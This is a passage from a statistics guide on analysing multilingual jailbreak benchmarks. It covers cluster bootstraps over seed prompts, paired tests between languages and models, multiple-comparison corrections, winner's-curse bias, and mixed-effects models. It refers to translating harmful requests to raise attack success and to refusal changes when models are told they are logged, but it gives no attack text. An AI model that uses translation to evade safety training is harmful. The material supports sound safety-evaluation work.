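| Whole seeds | 1.40 points |
| Single rows | 0.73 points |
| Seeds, then responses within each seed | 1.52 points |
| Responses within each seed, keeping all 300 seeds | 0.58 points |

The hierarchical version is about 8% too large for the average over these ten languages, and adding seeds doesn't reduce the excess. Differences between responses within a seed already contribute to the variation among the 300 seed averages, and the second draw adds that contribution again. The second draw would imitate a study in which each seed had its own random selection of languages, but here every seed appears once in each of the same ten.

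The second draw is a bigger problem for comparisons between languages. Each language is missing from 35% of the drawn seeds, and only 41% contain both English and Zulu. The two languages' rates are then computed partly from different seeds, so a seed's general success rate no longer cancels out of the difference between them.

### Percentile, BCa and studentised intervals

The percentile interval is the simplest of several intervals that can be built from the same redraws, but it is too narrow in small samples. In the television example, it is a fifth narrower than the usual t interval, which runs from about 8.2 to 10.2 minutes. This happens because redraws vary slightly less than new samples would, by a factor of √((n − 1)/n), and because the percentile method doesn't account for uncertainty in the standard deviation. When prompts share a seed, n is the number of seeds. With 20 seeds, the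 percentile interval is about 9% narrower than the t interval, and with 300 it is less than 1% narrower.

Hesterberg describes a simple repair, the expanded percentile interval, which reads off percentiles further out. For 20 seeds, they are the 1.6th and 98.4th.

The BCa (bias-corrected and accelerated) interval also changes the percentiles, but for other reasons. One correction depends on the share of bootstrap results that fall below the original estimate, which would be half if the estimate were their median. The other depends on how skewed the data are, which the program measures by leaving out one cluster at a time. In a translated benchmark, each cluster must be a whole seed, but software written for independent rows leaves out a single response instead. For the invented dataset, BCa uses roughly the 2.9th and 97.9th percentiles, so both ends of the interval move up slightly.

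The studentised interval, or bootstrap-t, calculates a standard error within every redraw as well as the statistic:

t* = (redrawn estimate − original estimate) / redrawn standard error

The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of t* replace −1.96 and 1.96, and they swap ends:

interval = estimate − t*(97.5%) × SE to estimate − t*(2.5%) × SE

The swap is easy to get wrong. A sample that misses the few seeds with high averages has both a low estimate and a small standard error, which makes t* strongly negative. The true rate may then be well above the estimate, so the interval should extend further upwards.

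Hesterberg also gives a skewness-adjusted t interval, which makes much the same correction without any redraws:

estimate + ( κ(1 + 2t²) ± t ) × SE, where κ = skewness / (6√n)

If the seeds' underlying rates follow a beta distribution, the skewness of their averages is about 1.27, and the intervals are approximately:

| Interval | 300 seeds | 20 seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary t | 17.2% to 22.8% | 8.6% to 31.4% |
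| Percentile | 17.3% to 22.8% | 10.3% to 31.1% |
| BCa | 17.4% to 22.9% | 11.4% to 33.0% |
| Skewness-adjusted t | 17.4% to 22.9% | 11.1% to 33.9% |

The choice of interval makes little difference with 300 seeds and a 20% success rate. With 20 seeds, the skewness-adjusted interval is close to the log-odds interval of 10.9% to 33.7%.

### The warning about samples under 100

Arawjo advises strongly against bootstrap intervals for samples of fewer than 100 items. The advice rests on simulations for evalstats, a Python package that chooses intervals and tests automatically. The simulations used yes-or-no outcomes with 12 true success rates from 2% to 98%, and scores between 0 and 1 with 14 differently shaped distributions, one of them with 70% zeros. For each combination of distribution and sample size, the program generated 2,000 datasets and counted how often a 95% interval contained the true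 average. The coverage, averaged over the distributions, was:

| Data and interval | 15 items | 30 | 50 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no: percentile | 69.4% | 79.7% | 87.8% | 90.4% | 91.4% |
| Yes or no: BCa | 67.8% | 79.2% | 87.9% | 91.2% | 92.9% |
| Yes or no: studentised | 59.8% | 74.0% | 77.2% | 84.1% | 87.5% |
| Yes or no: Wilson | 95.6% | 95.9% | 95.2% | 96.0% | 94.6% |
| Scores from 0 to 1: percentile | 86.2% | 90.5% | 92.3% | 93.5% | 94.0% |
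| Scores from 0 to 1: BCa | 87.4% | 91.7% | 93.4% | 94.4% | 94.7% |
| Scores from 0 to 1: studentised | 88.8% | 90.4% | 92.2% | 94.3% | 94.9% |
| Scores from 0 to 1: t on the log-odds scale | 95.4% | 95.3% | 95.1% | 95.0% | 95.1% |

Very high and very low success rates explain much of the failure on yes-or-no data. At a true rate of 2%, 74% of samples of 15 contain no successes, which gives a bootstrap interval of zero width that misses the true rate. On samples from real benchmark results, percentile intervals for yes-or-no outcomes did better, with coverage of 85.5% at 15 items and 95.3% at 100. But safety benchmarks often have rates near zero, so the extreme cases matter for them.

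Arawjo prefers the Wilson and log-odds intervals because of these results. For the difference between two conditions measured on the same yes-or-no items, Arawjo prefers the Bonett-Price interval, a formula that slightly adjusts the counts. Its coverage stayed above 96% at every sample size in the table, while the coverage of percentile intervals rose from 62.9% at 15 items to only 88.6% at 100. The smooth bootstrap, which adds a little random noise to the redrawn values, was the best bootstrap method for scores, but its intervals became wider than necessary as samples grew.

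These simulations treated the items as independent, without clusters, so for a translated benchmark the number to compare with 100 is the number of seeds. The warning applies to a set of 50 seeds in 60 languages, which is well below 100 seeds despite having 3,000 responses, but not to the invented dataset, which has 300 seeds. Since a seed's average over ten languages lies between 0 and 1, the lower half of the table is the better guide to the pooled rate. To use evalstats for such data, an analyst can first average each seed's responses and then enter the averages as scores.

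### When there are few seeds

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* tested bootstrap confidence intervals on simulated clustered data. The texts came from 5 to 50 people, with either about 3 or about 30 texts per person, and the classifier labelled 90% of them correctly on average. One version of each bootstrap added an invented person with one correct and one incorrect label before resampling. With 20 people and about 30 texts each, this version had coverage of 91.7% for the cluster bootstrap and 94.7% for the hierarchical bootstrap. With about 3 texts each, the hierarchical bootstrap was too conservative.

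The hierarchical bootstrap probably did well because two errors cancelled. With 20 clusters, the percentile method makes intervals about 9% too narrow, and in the 30-text design the second draw widens them by about 11%. With 3 texts per person, the second draw widens them by about 22%, which overcorrects. The good result is therefore not a reason to redraw languages within seeds.

An adjusted formula performed as well as the hierarchical bootstrap with 20 people and doesn't depend on such a coincidence. It multiplies the effective number of observations by (1.96/t)², where t is the larger multiplier used when there are few clusters (2.09 for 20 clusters), and uses the result in the Wilson formula. For 20 seeds in ten languages, the adjustment reduces the effective number from 54 to 47, and the interval is 11.1% to 33.4%.

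Economists with few clusters often use the wild cluster bootstrap, which keeps every cluster but randomly changes the signs of the clusters' deviations. To test whether the true rate could be 10%, the method subtracts 10% from each seed's average, reverses the sign of each resulting deviation with probability one half, and calculates a t statistic. Repeating the random sign changes thousands of times gives the range of t values to expect if 10% were correct. The confidence interval consists of all the rates that this test doesn't reject.

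With five clusters, the method has only 2⁵ = 32 possible patterns of signs. Reversing every sign gives a t of the same size, so a two-sided p-value can't be smaller than 2/32, or 6.25%. The coin flips also make deviations in either direction equally likely, which is wrong when most seed averages are near zero. Differences between two conditions on the same seeds are usually more symmetrical, so the method is better for comparing conditions than for estimating single rates.

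### When no attack succeeds

If none of the 3,000 responses is a success, no redrawn response is either, so every bootstrap interval runs from 0% to 0%, however many redraws are used. The upper bound based on the number of seeds still applies, and it is 1% for 300 seeds with no successes.

The bootstrap does nearly as badly when only one seed succeeded in some language. In that case, 37% of the redraws leave that seed out and hardly any include it more than three times. The upper 95% bound on the any-language rate is then 3/300, or 1.0%, compared with 1.6% by the exact method.

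*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* proposes the addition described above, an invented cluster with one success and one failure, for small samples with rates near 0% or 100%. This improved coverage in simulations with true rates up to 95%, but it doesn't solve the problem of a completely clean result, because the invented data then determine the upper end of the interval. With 300 clean seeds and one invented seed of this kind, the upper end for the pooled rate is about 0.1%, the same as if all 3,000 responses were independent. An invented seed with five successes and five failures would raise it to 0.5%.

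### Ratios, ranks and the highest rate

For the plain pooled rate, the bootstrap has no advantage over the formula and takes more computing time. The bootstrap is worth using when the formula would be long or unfamiliar.

For a weighted average, the analyst recalculates the rate in each language on every redraw, applies the fixed weights, and saves the result. Missing responses need no special treatment, because each drawn seed is included with whatever responses it has.

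Ratios work in the same way. Suppose 46 of 300 attacks succeed in English and 81 in Zulu, so Zulu's rate is 1.76 times as high. If the correlation between the two languages is 0.3, the interval for the ratio is roughly 1.3 to 2.3. A ratio becomes useless when its denominator is close to zero. ChatGPT gave 89 unsafe answers to the MultiJail prompts in Bengali and 2 in English. About 13% of redraws would contain neither of the two English ones, leaving the ratio undefined. Dropping those redraws would hide the most extreme cases, so reporting the difference between the rates is better.

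Saving the rank of every language on each redraw shows how uncertain the ranks are. In the earlier example, Thai, Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu had 81 successes each, and the other six languages had 46 each. Each of the four would rank highest in about a quarter of the redraws and would almost never rank below any of the six. The results clearly support dividing the languages into these two groups, but not ordering the top four.

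The bootstrap exaggerates the highest rate among the languages. If the true rate is 20% in all ten languages, the highest observed rate will average about 23%, because some languages will score above 20% by chance. Redrawing the seeds adds more random variation, so the highest rate in the redraws averages about 24%, and the percentile interval can lie entirely above the true 20%. One solution is to find the worst language using half of the seeds and estimate its rate on the other half. This raises the standard error from 2.3 points to 3.3, but the selection no longer biases the estimate.

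### When seeds and languages are both samples

A claim about languages in general requires resampling languages as well as seeds. The pigeonhole bootstrap does this by drawing rows and columns independently and keeping the cells where they meet. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (Owen, 2007) studies the method for large tables such as film ratings. For the invented dataset, the analyst draws 300 seeds and, separately, ten languages, both with replacement. Every drawn seed gets the same ten drawn languages, so if Thai comes up twice, it counts twice for every seed. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) recommends the method for a similar design, in which participants respond to a small set of items.

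The pigeonhole bootstrap somewhat overstates the variance. The earlier two-way calculation subtracted the row variance and gave a total of 5.04 squared percentage points, but the bootstrap in effect adds the row variance. After small corrections for the number of seeds and languages, the bootstrap variance is 5.89, and the standard error is 2.4 points instead of 2.2.

Seeds and languages are crossed, meaning that every seed appears in every language. McCullagh proved that, for crossed data, no resampling scheme that chooses its redraws without looking at the outcomes can match the correct estimate of the variance for all datasets, even approximately as the table grows. The correct estimate includes a subtraction, as in the two-way calculation, so it is negative for some datasets, but the variance of a set of redrawn averages can never be negative. The proof doesn't rule out schemes that adapt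 their redraws to the outcomes, though McCullagh thought it most unlikely that the one he considered would work.

In practice, the error tends to make the variance estimate too large, which is the safer direction. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (Owen and Eckles, 2012) shows that with two crossed factors the estimate is at most about three times too large, and that it approaches that limit only when neither factor has much effect of its own. The ordinary row bootstrap can be wrong by far more. In 100 million Netflix ratings, it would understate the variance due to differences between films by a factor of about 56,200.

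Owen and Eckles also extend the method to more factors, such as seeds, languages and models. The extended method gives each seed, language and model a random weight with a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, then weights each response by the product of its three weights. With three factors, it counts the variation specific to one combination of seed, language and model up to seven times, so the intervals may be noticeably too wide if that variation is large.

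With only ten language clusters, the percentile interval is again too narrow. A t interval using the pigeonhole standard error of 2.4 points and a multiplier of 2.26 is safer, and runs from 14.5% to 25.5%. The two-way formula gave a similar interval of about 15% to 25%, so there is little reason to prefer the bootstrap for a simple average.

### The cluster option in evalci

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library whose function cluster_ci performs the cluster bootstrap, which draws whole clusters instead of single observations. Chandrahas intends the function for repeated answers to one question and for questions about a shared passage. Translations of one seed have the same structure.

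The library takes a table with one row per result and columns for the item, the model and the score. In many translated benchmarks, every translation has its own item number. Clustering by that number would put each result in a separate cluster and reproduce the naive interval, so each cluster has to contain all the results from one seed. The library's Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals don't correct for shared seeds because they assume independent items. Its comparison function doesn't either, because it uses one difference per item and would count ten translations as ten separate differences.

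Chandrahas checked the library's bootstrap intervals on 200 synthetic datasets. That is enough to catch a serious programming error, but it leaves the measured coverage with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the check can't reliably distinguish 95% coverage from 93%.

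## Comparing languages and comparing models

Multilingual safety papers often report that a model is less safe in one language than in another, or that one model is safer than another. Both claims compare results on the same seed prompts. Seeds that succeed in every language make the pooled rate less certain but largely cancel out of the gap between two languages, so the standard error of a difference has to be calculated from the difference on each seed, not from the two separate rates.

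### Two languages on the same seeds

Suppose the results for English and Swahili on the 300 seeds are:

| | Swahili succeeds | Swahili fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **English succeeds** | 24 | 12 | 36 |
| **English fails** | 48 | 216 | 264 |
| **Total** | 72 | 228 | 300 |

The attack success rate is 12% in English and 24% in Swahili. Each seed has a paired difference, which is 1 if the attack succeeded only in Swahili, −1 if it succeeded only in English, and 0 if the two languages agreed. The average of these 300 values is the gap between the rates. If b seeds succeed only in Swahili and c only in English, out of m seeds, then

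d = (b − c) / m

standard error = √( ((b + c) / m − d²) / m )

Here d is 36/300, or 12 points, and the standard error is √((0.20 − 0.0144) / 300), or 2.5 points. The 95% interval is 7.1 to 16.9 points.

Without the table, an analyst might combine the standard errors of the two rates, 1.9 and 2.5 points, as √(SE_A² + SE_B²). That gives 3.1 points and an interval of 5.9 to 18.1, which would be correct if the Swahili prompts came from 300 other seeds. Miller gives the formula that connects the two versions:

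paired standard error = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × r )

The correlation r between the two columns is 0.37 in this example. The same totals, 36 and 72, could also arise with other correlations:

| Both succeed | English only | Swahili only | Correlation | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0 | 36 | 0.66 | 1.9 points |
| 24 | 12 | 48 | 0.37 | 2.5 points |
| 9 | 27 | 63 | 0.01 | 3.1 points |
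| 0 | 36 | 72 | −0.21 | 3.4 points |

Readers therefore can't calculate the right interval from the rate in each language alone. They also need b and c, or the correlation. Pairing widens the interval when the correlation is negative, which is rare for translations of the same request. Pairing has no effect if a model complies with every prompt in one of the languages, as Llama-3.1-8B did in Yoruba.

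When few seeds have different results in the two languages, the Bonett-Price interval is safer than the plain formula. It adds 1 to b, 1 to c and 2 to m before applying the same formula. For English and Swahili it gives 7.0 to 16.9 points, almost the same as the plain formula. If all 300 seeds had the same result in both languages, the plain formula would give an interval of zero width, while Bonett-Price would give about 0.9 points on either side of zero.

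### McNemar's test

McNemar's test asks whether two paired rates differ. Seeds on which the languages agree say nothing about which language has the higher rate, so the test uses only the discordant seeds, those on which they disagree. If the true rates are equal, a discordant seed is as likely to favour one language as the other. The 60 discordant seeds should then split like 60 coin tosses, and the test statistic measures how far they depart from an even split:

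χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = 36² / 60 = 21.6

The p-value is about 0.000003.

An ordinary chi-square test on the totals, 36 of 300 against 72 of 300, gives a statistic of 14.6. It is the wrong test because it treats the results as coming from 600 separate seeds, which overstates the random variation in the gap. With a correlation of 0.3, it would give false positives about 2% of the time instead of 5%, and it would miss more real differences. The choice of test can change a conclusion, as an example in *Biostatistics*, a guide to two-by-two tables, shows. Of 156 patients, 63 could walk more than 500 metres before an operation and 80 could afterwards. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.024, whereas the ordinary test on the same totals would give 0.053.

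Marx and Dunaiski used an ordinary chi-square test to compare harmful responses to translated prompts in five languages, obtained p = 0.089, and concluded that language did not determine whether a response was harmful. The test probably understated the evidence for a difference, and in any case a p-value above 0.05 does not show that the languages were equal.

Software offers several versions of McNemar's test. The exact version calculates the coin-toss probabilities directly instead of using the chi-square approximation. The mid-p version subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided p-value. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared the versions in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and no true difference. The false positive rate averaged 2.0% for the exact test, 3.5% for the mid-p test and 4.3% for the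 plain formula. It never exceeded 5% for the mid-p test or 5.4% for the plain formula. Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-p test, or the plain formula if very slightly exceeding 5% is acceptable, and advise against the exact test.

Cochran's Q extends McNemar's test to any number of languages. With C_j successes in language j, an average of C̄ successes per language, and k languages,

Q = k(k − 1) × Σ_j (C_j − C̄)² / D

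where D counts the discordant pairs of outcomes over all seeds and all pairs of languages. In the earlier example with 81 successes in each of four languages and 46 in each of the other six, D is 3,024 and Q is 87.5. An ordinary chi-square test on the ten totals gives 61.3, smaller by a factor of 0.7, which is 1 − ρ. A large Q is evidence that some of the languages differ, but it doesn't identify them. The chi-square approximation for Q also assumes that all pairs of languages are about equally correlated. Shuffling each seed's outcomes among the languages several thousand times avoids relying on the approximation. Garg and colleagues made this check on 48 Q tests of differently worded notes to the model, and reached the same decision about significance in every one.

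### Two models over all languages

When two models each answer all 3,000 prompts, every seed provides ten pairs of responses. Entering all 3,000 pairs into McNemar's test would repeat the naive interval's mistake of treating responses from the same seed as independent. The remedy is to subtract, for each seed, the share of variants that succeeded against model B from the share that succeeded against model A. The average of the 300 differences is the gap between the models, and the standard deviation of the differences divided by √300 is the standard error of that gap. Miller's paired and clustered formula gives practically the same result.

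Suppose model A has a 20% success rate and model B 17%. The correlation between the two models is 0.5 for the seed shares and 0.4 for responses to the same variant. Four ways of treating these data give very different intervals for the 3-point gap:

| What the analyst treats as independent | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 6,000 responses | 1.0 points | 1.0 to 5.0 |
| 3,000 pairs of responses | 0.8 points | 1.5 to 4.5 |
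| 300 seed averages for each model, unpaired | 1.9 points | −0.8 to 6.8 |
| 300 seed-level differences | 1.4 points | 0.3 to 5.7 |

Only the last row gives the right interval for a claim about seeds like these. Pairing without clustering gives the narrowest interval, and clustering without pairing makes the interval too wide to show the difference. In Miller's example, two fictional models score 75.3% and 78.0% on MGSM, a mathematics benchmark in ten languages. With pairing and clustering, the interval for the gap runs from −6.1 to 0.7 points. Treating all the answers as independent would give about −5.0 to −0.4, which would make the second model appear significantly better.

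There is also a version of McNemar's test for several pairs per cluster, which Durkalski and colleagues developed. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* used it to compare people's answers to a set of questions with the answers relatives gave on their behalf. If D_i is the difference between the two models' shares for seed i, the statistic is

χ² = (Σ D_i)² / Σ D_i²

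In the example it is 4.8, with a p-value of 0.03.

### Whether a language gap differs between models

Finding that model A is significantly less safe in Swahili than in English, while model B is not, does not show that the gap between languages differs between the models. Suppose the gap is 6 points for model A, with an interval of 1.1 to 10.9, and 4 points for model B, with an interval of −0.9 to 8.9. Only the first interval excludes zero, but the gaps are 2 points apart.

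The claim needs a test of its own, on a difference between differences. For each seed, the analyst calculates

g_i = (Swahili − English for model A) − (Swahili − English for model B)

and then treats the 300 values like any other seed-level differences. If a seed's reaction to Swahili in one model is unrelated to its reaction in the other, the standard error here is √(2.5² + 2.5²), or 3.5 points. The interval for the 2-point difference is −4.9 to 8.9, so the data don't show that the models differ.

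This mistake is common in other fields. *Claims of sex-dependent effects in the behavioral and brain sciences* examined 200 articles with such a claim in the title. In 111 of them, the researchers had tested females and males separately and treated the different p-values as evidence of a sex difference. According to *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences*, researchers who needed to test the difference between two effects did so only 29% of the time.

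Language gaps can differ greatly between models. Garg and colleagues compared refusals of harmful prompts in five Indian languages with refusals in English, for four models. Ten of the 20 comparisons were significant after correction for multiple testing. The model refused more often than in English in three of these and less often in seven. The odds of refusal in Kannada were 5.3 times those in English for Gemma-3-27B (interval 3.1 to 9.0), but only 0.59 times for Qwen3-32B (interval 0.47 to 0.75). Pooled over all four models, the ratio for Kannada was 0.97, which would suggest that the language made no difference, so an average over models is a poor summary when their gaps point in opposite directions.

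### Nine languages against English

With ten languages, there are nine comparisons against English. If no language truly differed from English and the nine tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. The tests all use the same English results, so their errors tend to occur together. That lowers the chance to about 27%, which is still more than five times the stated 5%.

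*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* measured the same problem for models. In a simulation with 2,000 repetitions, four equally good models answered the same 400 questions. Testing all six pairs without correction gave at least one false finding in 19.2% of repetitions, compared with the 26.5% expected from six independent tests. The Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests, lowered the rate to 4.2%. A single test of whether any of the models differed gave a false finding in 5.2% of repetitions. On real answers from six models to 1,497 questions, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and three afterwards.

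Holm's correction gives the same protection as Bonferroni's and detects at least as many differences. It works as follows:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/9, the next with 0.05/8, the one after that with 0.05/7, and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. Only the comparisons before it are significant.

Suppose one model has these results, with 36 successes in English and p-values from McNemar's test:

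| Language | Seeds succeeding only in it | Only in English | p-value | Holm threshold | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 48 | 12 | 0.000003 | 0.0056 | yes |
| Zulu | 45 | 13 | 0.00003 | 0.0063 | yes |
| Yoruba | 40 | 14 | 0.0004 | 0.0071 | yes |
| Thai | 36 | 14 | 0.0019 | 0.0083 | yes |
| Bengali | 33 | 15 | 0.0094 | 0.0100 | yes |
| Hindi | 29 | 14 | 0.022 | 0.0125 | no |
| Arabic | 27 | 13 | 0.027 | 0.0167 | no |
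| Chinese | 22 | 15 | 0.25 | 0.025 | no |
| Spanish | 17 | 14 | 0.59 | 0.05 | no |

Seven languages have p-values below 0.05, but only five remain significant after Holm's correction. Bonferroni would use a threshold of 0.0056 for every language, and Bengali would no longer be significant either. Holm's correction is valid however the tests depend on one another, so the shared seeds and shared English results don't invalidate it.

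Researchers sometimes count the languages with p-values below 0.05 and report that a system is better in, say, seven of nine. Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017), in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, explain why this count is unreliable. With 100 independent tests and no real differences, the count would average five, and the chance of at least one false claim would be 99.4%. They propose a lower bound on the number of languages with a real difference. For dependent datasets, they compute it by multiplying the sorted p-values by the same factors as Holm's correction. In the example, an analyst can say with 95% confidence that at least five of the nine languages differ from English.

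The intervals must also be wider if all nine are to contain their true values at once in 95% of repetitions. For nine comparisons, a multiplier of 2.77 instead of 1.96 is enough. This widens the Swahili interval from 7.1–16.9 points to 5.1–18.9 points.

A single broader test is sometimes more informative than many corrected ones. Garg and colleagues compared two notes added to the prompts. Both told the model that its responses were being logged, but only one mentioned review by a safety team. They tested the difference separately for each model and language, and 11 of the 24 tests were significant before Holm's correction and four after it. Yet refusals rose in all 24 cases, by 4.6 points on average, with an interval of 3.6 to 5.7. This was strong evidence for an average effect, although most of the individual results were too imprecise to be conclusive. For the same reason, an analyst interested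 in low-resource languages as a group could average each seed's outcomes over those languages, subtract its English outcome, and run one test on the 300 differences.

### The rate in the worst language

Benchmark papers often highlight the language with the highest attack success rate. That rate tends to overestimate the language's true rate, as the earlier example of ten languages with equal true rates showed. Holm's correction doesn't help because it adjusts the p-values, not the estimated rates.

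If all ten languages have the same true rate, the expected excess is about

1.54 × (standard error of one language's rate) × √(1 − ρ)

The figure 1.54 is the average maximum of ten independent draws from a standard normal distribution. With a true rate of 20% and ρ = 0.3, the excess is 1.54 × 2.3 × 0.84, or about 3 points. Without the correlation, it would be 3.6 points. Sharing the seeds reduces the excess because a run of easy seeds raises every language's rate and doesn't affect which one comes out worst. The excess is also much smaller when one language is far worse than the others.

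The same bias affects the top score on a leaderboard. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the top scores on 14 benchmarks were between 0.09 and 3.86 points too high. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, the top two of 173 entries both scored 79.2%, and correcting for the bias reduces this to 78.3%. Seven of the 13 increases in the leading score during 2025 were smaller than this 0.9-point correction.

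Their method allows any correlation between models on the same task, so it can also be applied to languages that share seeds:

1. Draw m seeds with replacement, where m is smaller than the full number N. Xu and colleagues use N to the power 0.9, which is 169 for 300 seeds.
2. Find the language with the highest rate in the redraw, and subtract its rate in the full data from its rate in the redraw.
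3. Repeat some thousands of times and average the results.
4. Multiply the average by √(m/N) and subtract it from the highest observed rate.

The resamples are smaller than the original sample because the ordinary bootstrap fails when several languages are nearly tied. To test the correction on real benchmarks, Xu and colleagues ranked the models on half of the tasks and rescored them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 to 0.73 points.

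The interval needs correcting as well as the estimate. A simple solution is to widen all ten intervals with a multiplier of 2.81 so that they are correct together, which covers whichever language comes out worst. For Swahili's 24%, the interval widens from about 19% to 29% to about 17% to 31%. This is often wider than necessary. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) presents the zoom correction, which adapts to the amount of selection bias and allows any dependence between the candidates.

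The gap between English and the worst of nine languages is inflated in the same way. Naming one language in advance, for example because the developers are about to release a product where it is spoken, avoids the bias.

### An example: translating one part of a request

Most translated benchmarks translate the whole prompt. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (October 2026), Zhou, Yao and colleagues tested whether it matters which part of a prompt is translated. They divided each harmful request into the words that say what the assistant should produce (the request part) and the words that describe the harmful content (the operation part). Each part could be in English, Chinese or Spanish, which gives nine configurations, and any remaining words stayed in English. Of 300 sampled behaviours, 190 passed the filtering in all nine configurations. Each model answered every prompt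 once at temperature 0, and the main outcome was whether a judge model labelled the response a refusal.

The main contrast, paired by behaviour, is the refusal rate with only the request part translated minus the rate with only the operation part translated into the same language. A positive value means the model refused more often when the request part was translated. The last column subtracts the Chinese contrast from the Spanish one, also paired by behaviour.

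| Model | Spanish contrast (points) | Chinese contrast (points) | Spanish minus Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.3 (1.6 to 9.1) | 5.3 (1.1 to 9.5) | 0.0 (−4.9 to 5.4) |
| DeepSeek | 5.3 (1.6 to 8.9) | −0.5 (−2.6 to 1.6) | 5.8 (2.1 to 9.5) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.5 (0.0 to 1.6) | 1.6 (−0.5 to 4.2) | −1.1 (−3.7 to 1.6) |
| Mistral Small 4 | 13.7 (8.4 to 18.9) | 2.6 (−3.2 to 8.4) | 11.1 (4.7 to 17.9) |

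Before collecting these data, the researchers specified six tests, the three columns for each of Gemini and DeepSeek. Three of the four contrasts for these models are about 5.3 points, with intervals that exclude zero. But the intervals are not adjusted for multiple comparisons, and none of the three contrasts remains significant after Holm's correction. They rest on 12 discordant behaviours against 2 (Gemini in Spanish), 13 against 3 (Gemini in Chinese) and 12 against 2 (DeepSeek in Spanish), with exact p-values of 0.013, 0.021 and 0.013. DeepSeek's difference between Spanish and Chinese has the smallest p-value of the six, so Holm's correction multiplies the next smallest by five, which gives 0.065. The adjusted p-values for the other two contrasts are also 0.065.

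The failure is narrow and depends on Zhou, Yao and colleagues' use of the exact version of McNemar's test. The mid-p version would give p-values of 0.007, 0.013 and 0.007, and Holm-corrected values of just under 0.04 for all three. With a different judge model, the exact test gave corrected values of 0.017 and 0.025 for the two Spanish contrasts and 0.105 for Gemini's Chinese one. Choosing a test or a judge after seeing these results would defeat the purpose of specifying the analysis in advance. The fairest approach is to call the three contrasts suggestive and test them again on new requests.

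The researchers added GPT-5.4-mini and Mistral Small 4 after seeing the first results, so the comparisons for these two models are exploratory. GPT-5.4-mini refused at least 97.4% of the requests in every configuration, which left little room for a difference. Mistral's Spanish contrast of 13.7 points comes from 28 discordant behaviours in one direction and 2 in the other. The formula for paired differences gives a standard error of 2.7 points and reproduces the published interval to within a tenth of a point. The contrast remains significant after Holm's correction over twelve tests covering all four models, with a corrected p-value of about 0.00001, and it was 12.1 points with the second judge. Selection bias may have inflated this contrast because it is the largest of eight, but the bias is probably small because the next largest is more than 8 points lower.

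Mistral's Chinese contrast has 31 discordant behaviours and its Spanish contrast has 30, so the two intervals are almost equally wide. Only the Spanish interval excludes zero, because the Chinese discordant behaviours split more evenly, 18 to 13.

DeepSeek reacted differently to Spanish and Chinese, while Gemini's two contrasts were the same size, but the data don't establish that the models differ in this respect. A direct test on the 185 behaviours with complete results for both models estimated the difference at 5.9 points, with an interval of −0.5 to 12.4 and a p-value of 0.07.

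Even the Mistral result doesn't isolate the role of each part of the request. In Chinese, the translated operation parts averaged 14.3 characters and the request parts 6.1, so swapping the parts also changed how much of the prompt was in another language. Pairing by behaviour removes differences between requests, but it can't separate the effect of which part was translated from the effect of how much was translated, because both change within every pair.

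## Fitting a mixed-effects model with random prompt effects

A single mixed-effects model can estimate the rate in every language, the gaps between languages and the gaps between language models. It handles missing responses and can include other variables, such as the type of harm. However, the analyst has to make assumptions about how seeds vary, and omitting one term can make an interval much too narrow. Here, "regression" means the statistical model and "model" means the language model under test.

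### Building the regression in steps

A regression on yes-or-no outcomes usually works with log-odds, because probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. If an attack succeeds with probability p, its odds are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 20% has −1.39, and 1% has −4.60.

The simplest regression has only fixed effects. If p_ijk is the probability that seed i succeeds in language j against model k, then

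log-odds(p_ijk) = β_jk

with one coefficient β for each combination of language and model. This version treats all responses as independent, so its intervals have the same fault as the naive interval.

The second step adds a random intercept s_i for each seed, which raises or lowers the log-odds of that seed in every language and for every model. The third adds a random language effect within each seed, r_ij, which allows a seed to be unusually successful in Thai, say, whichever model answers. If the benchmark compares several models, a further term t_ik allows a seed to be unusually successful against one of them:

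log-odds(p_ijk) = β_jk + s_i + r_ij + t_ik

The regression assumes that each kind of random effect follows a bell curve centred on zero, and it estimates the three variances. In R, with the package lme4, the command is:

```
glmer(success ~ language * model
        + (1 | seed) + (1 | seed:language) + (1 | seed:model),
      family = binomial, data = responses)
```

| Term | What a large variance means | Claim that depends on it |
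|---|---|---|
| (1 \| seed) | Some requests succeed almost everywhere and others almost nowhere | Average rate |
| (1 \| seed:language) | Particular requests work in particular languages | Gap between languages |
| (1 \| seed:model) | Particular requests work against particular models | Gap between models |

To estimate a gap between two conditions, the regression needs a random slope, a term that lets the gap vary from seed to seed. Suppose one model answers every variant in the invented dataset ten times, with the earlier correlations of 0.3 between translations and 0.6 between repeated responses. The correct standard error for a gap between two languages is 1.9 percentage points. A regression on percentages with only a seed intercept would give about 0.8 points, because it would treat ten responses to the same Thai prompt as independent evidence about Thai.

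### Crossed effects and the dispute over random slopes

Older software for this kind of regression mostly assumed nested data, such as pupils who each belong to one school. The standard reference for crossed data, such as seeds and languages, is *Mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects for subjects and items* (Baayen, Davidson and Bates, 2008), which offered mixed-effects models as a replacement for the F statistics that Clark had proposed. A companion paper in the same journal, *Examples of mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects and with binomial data* (2008), extended the approach to yes-or-no outcomes.

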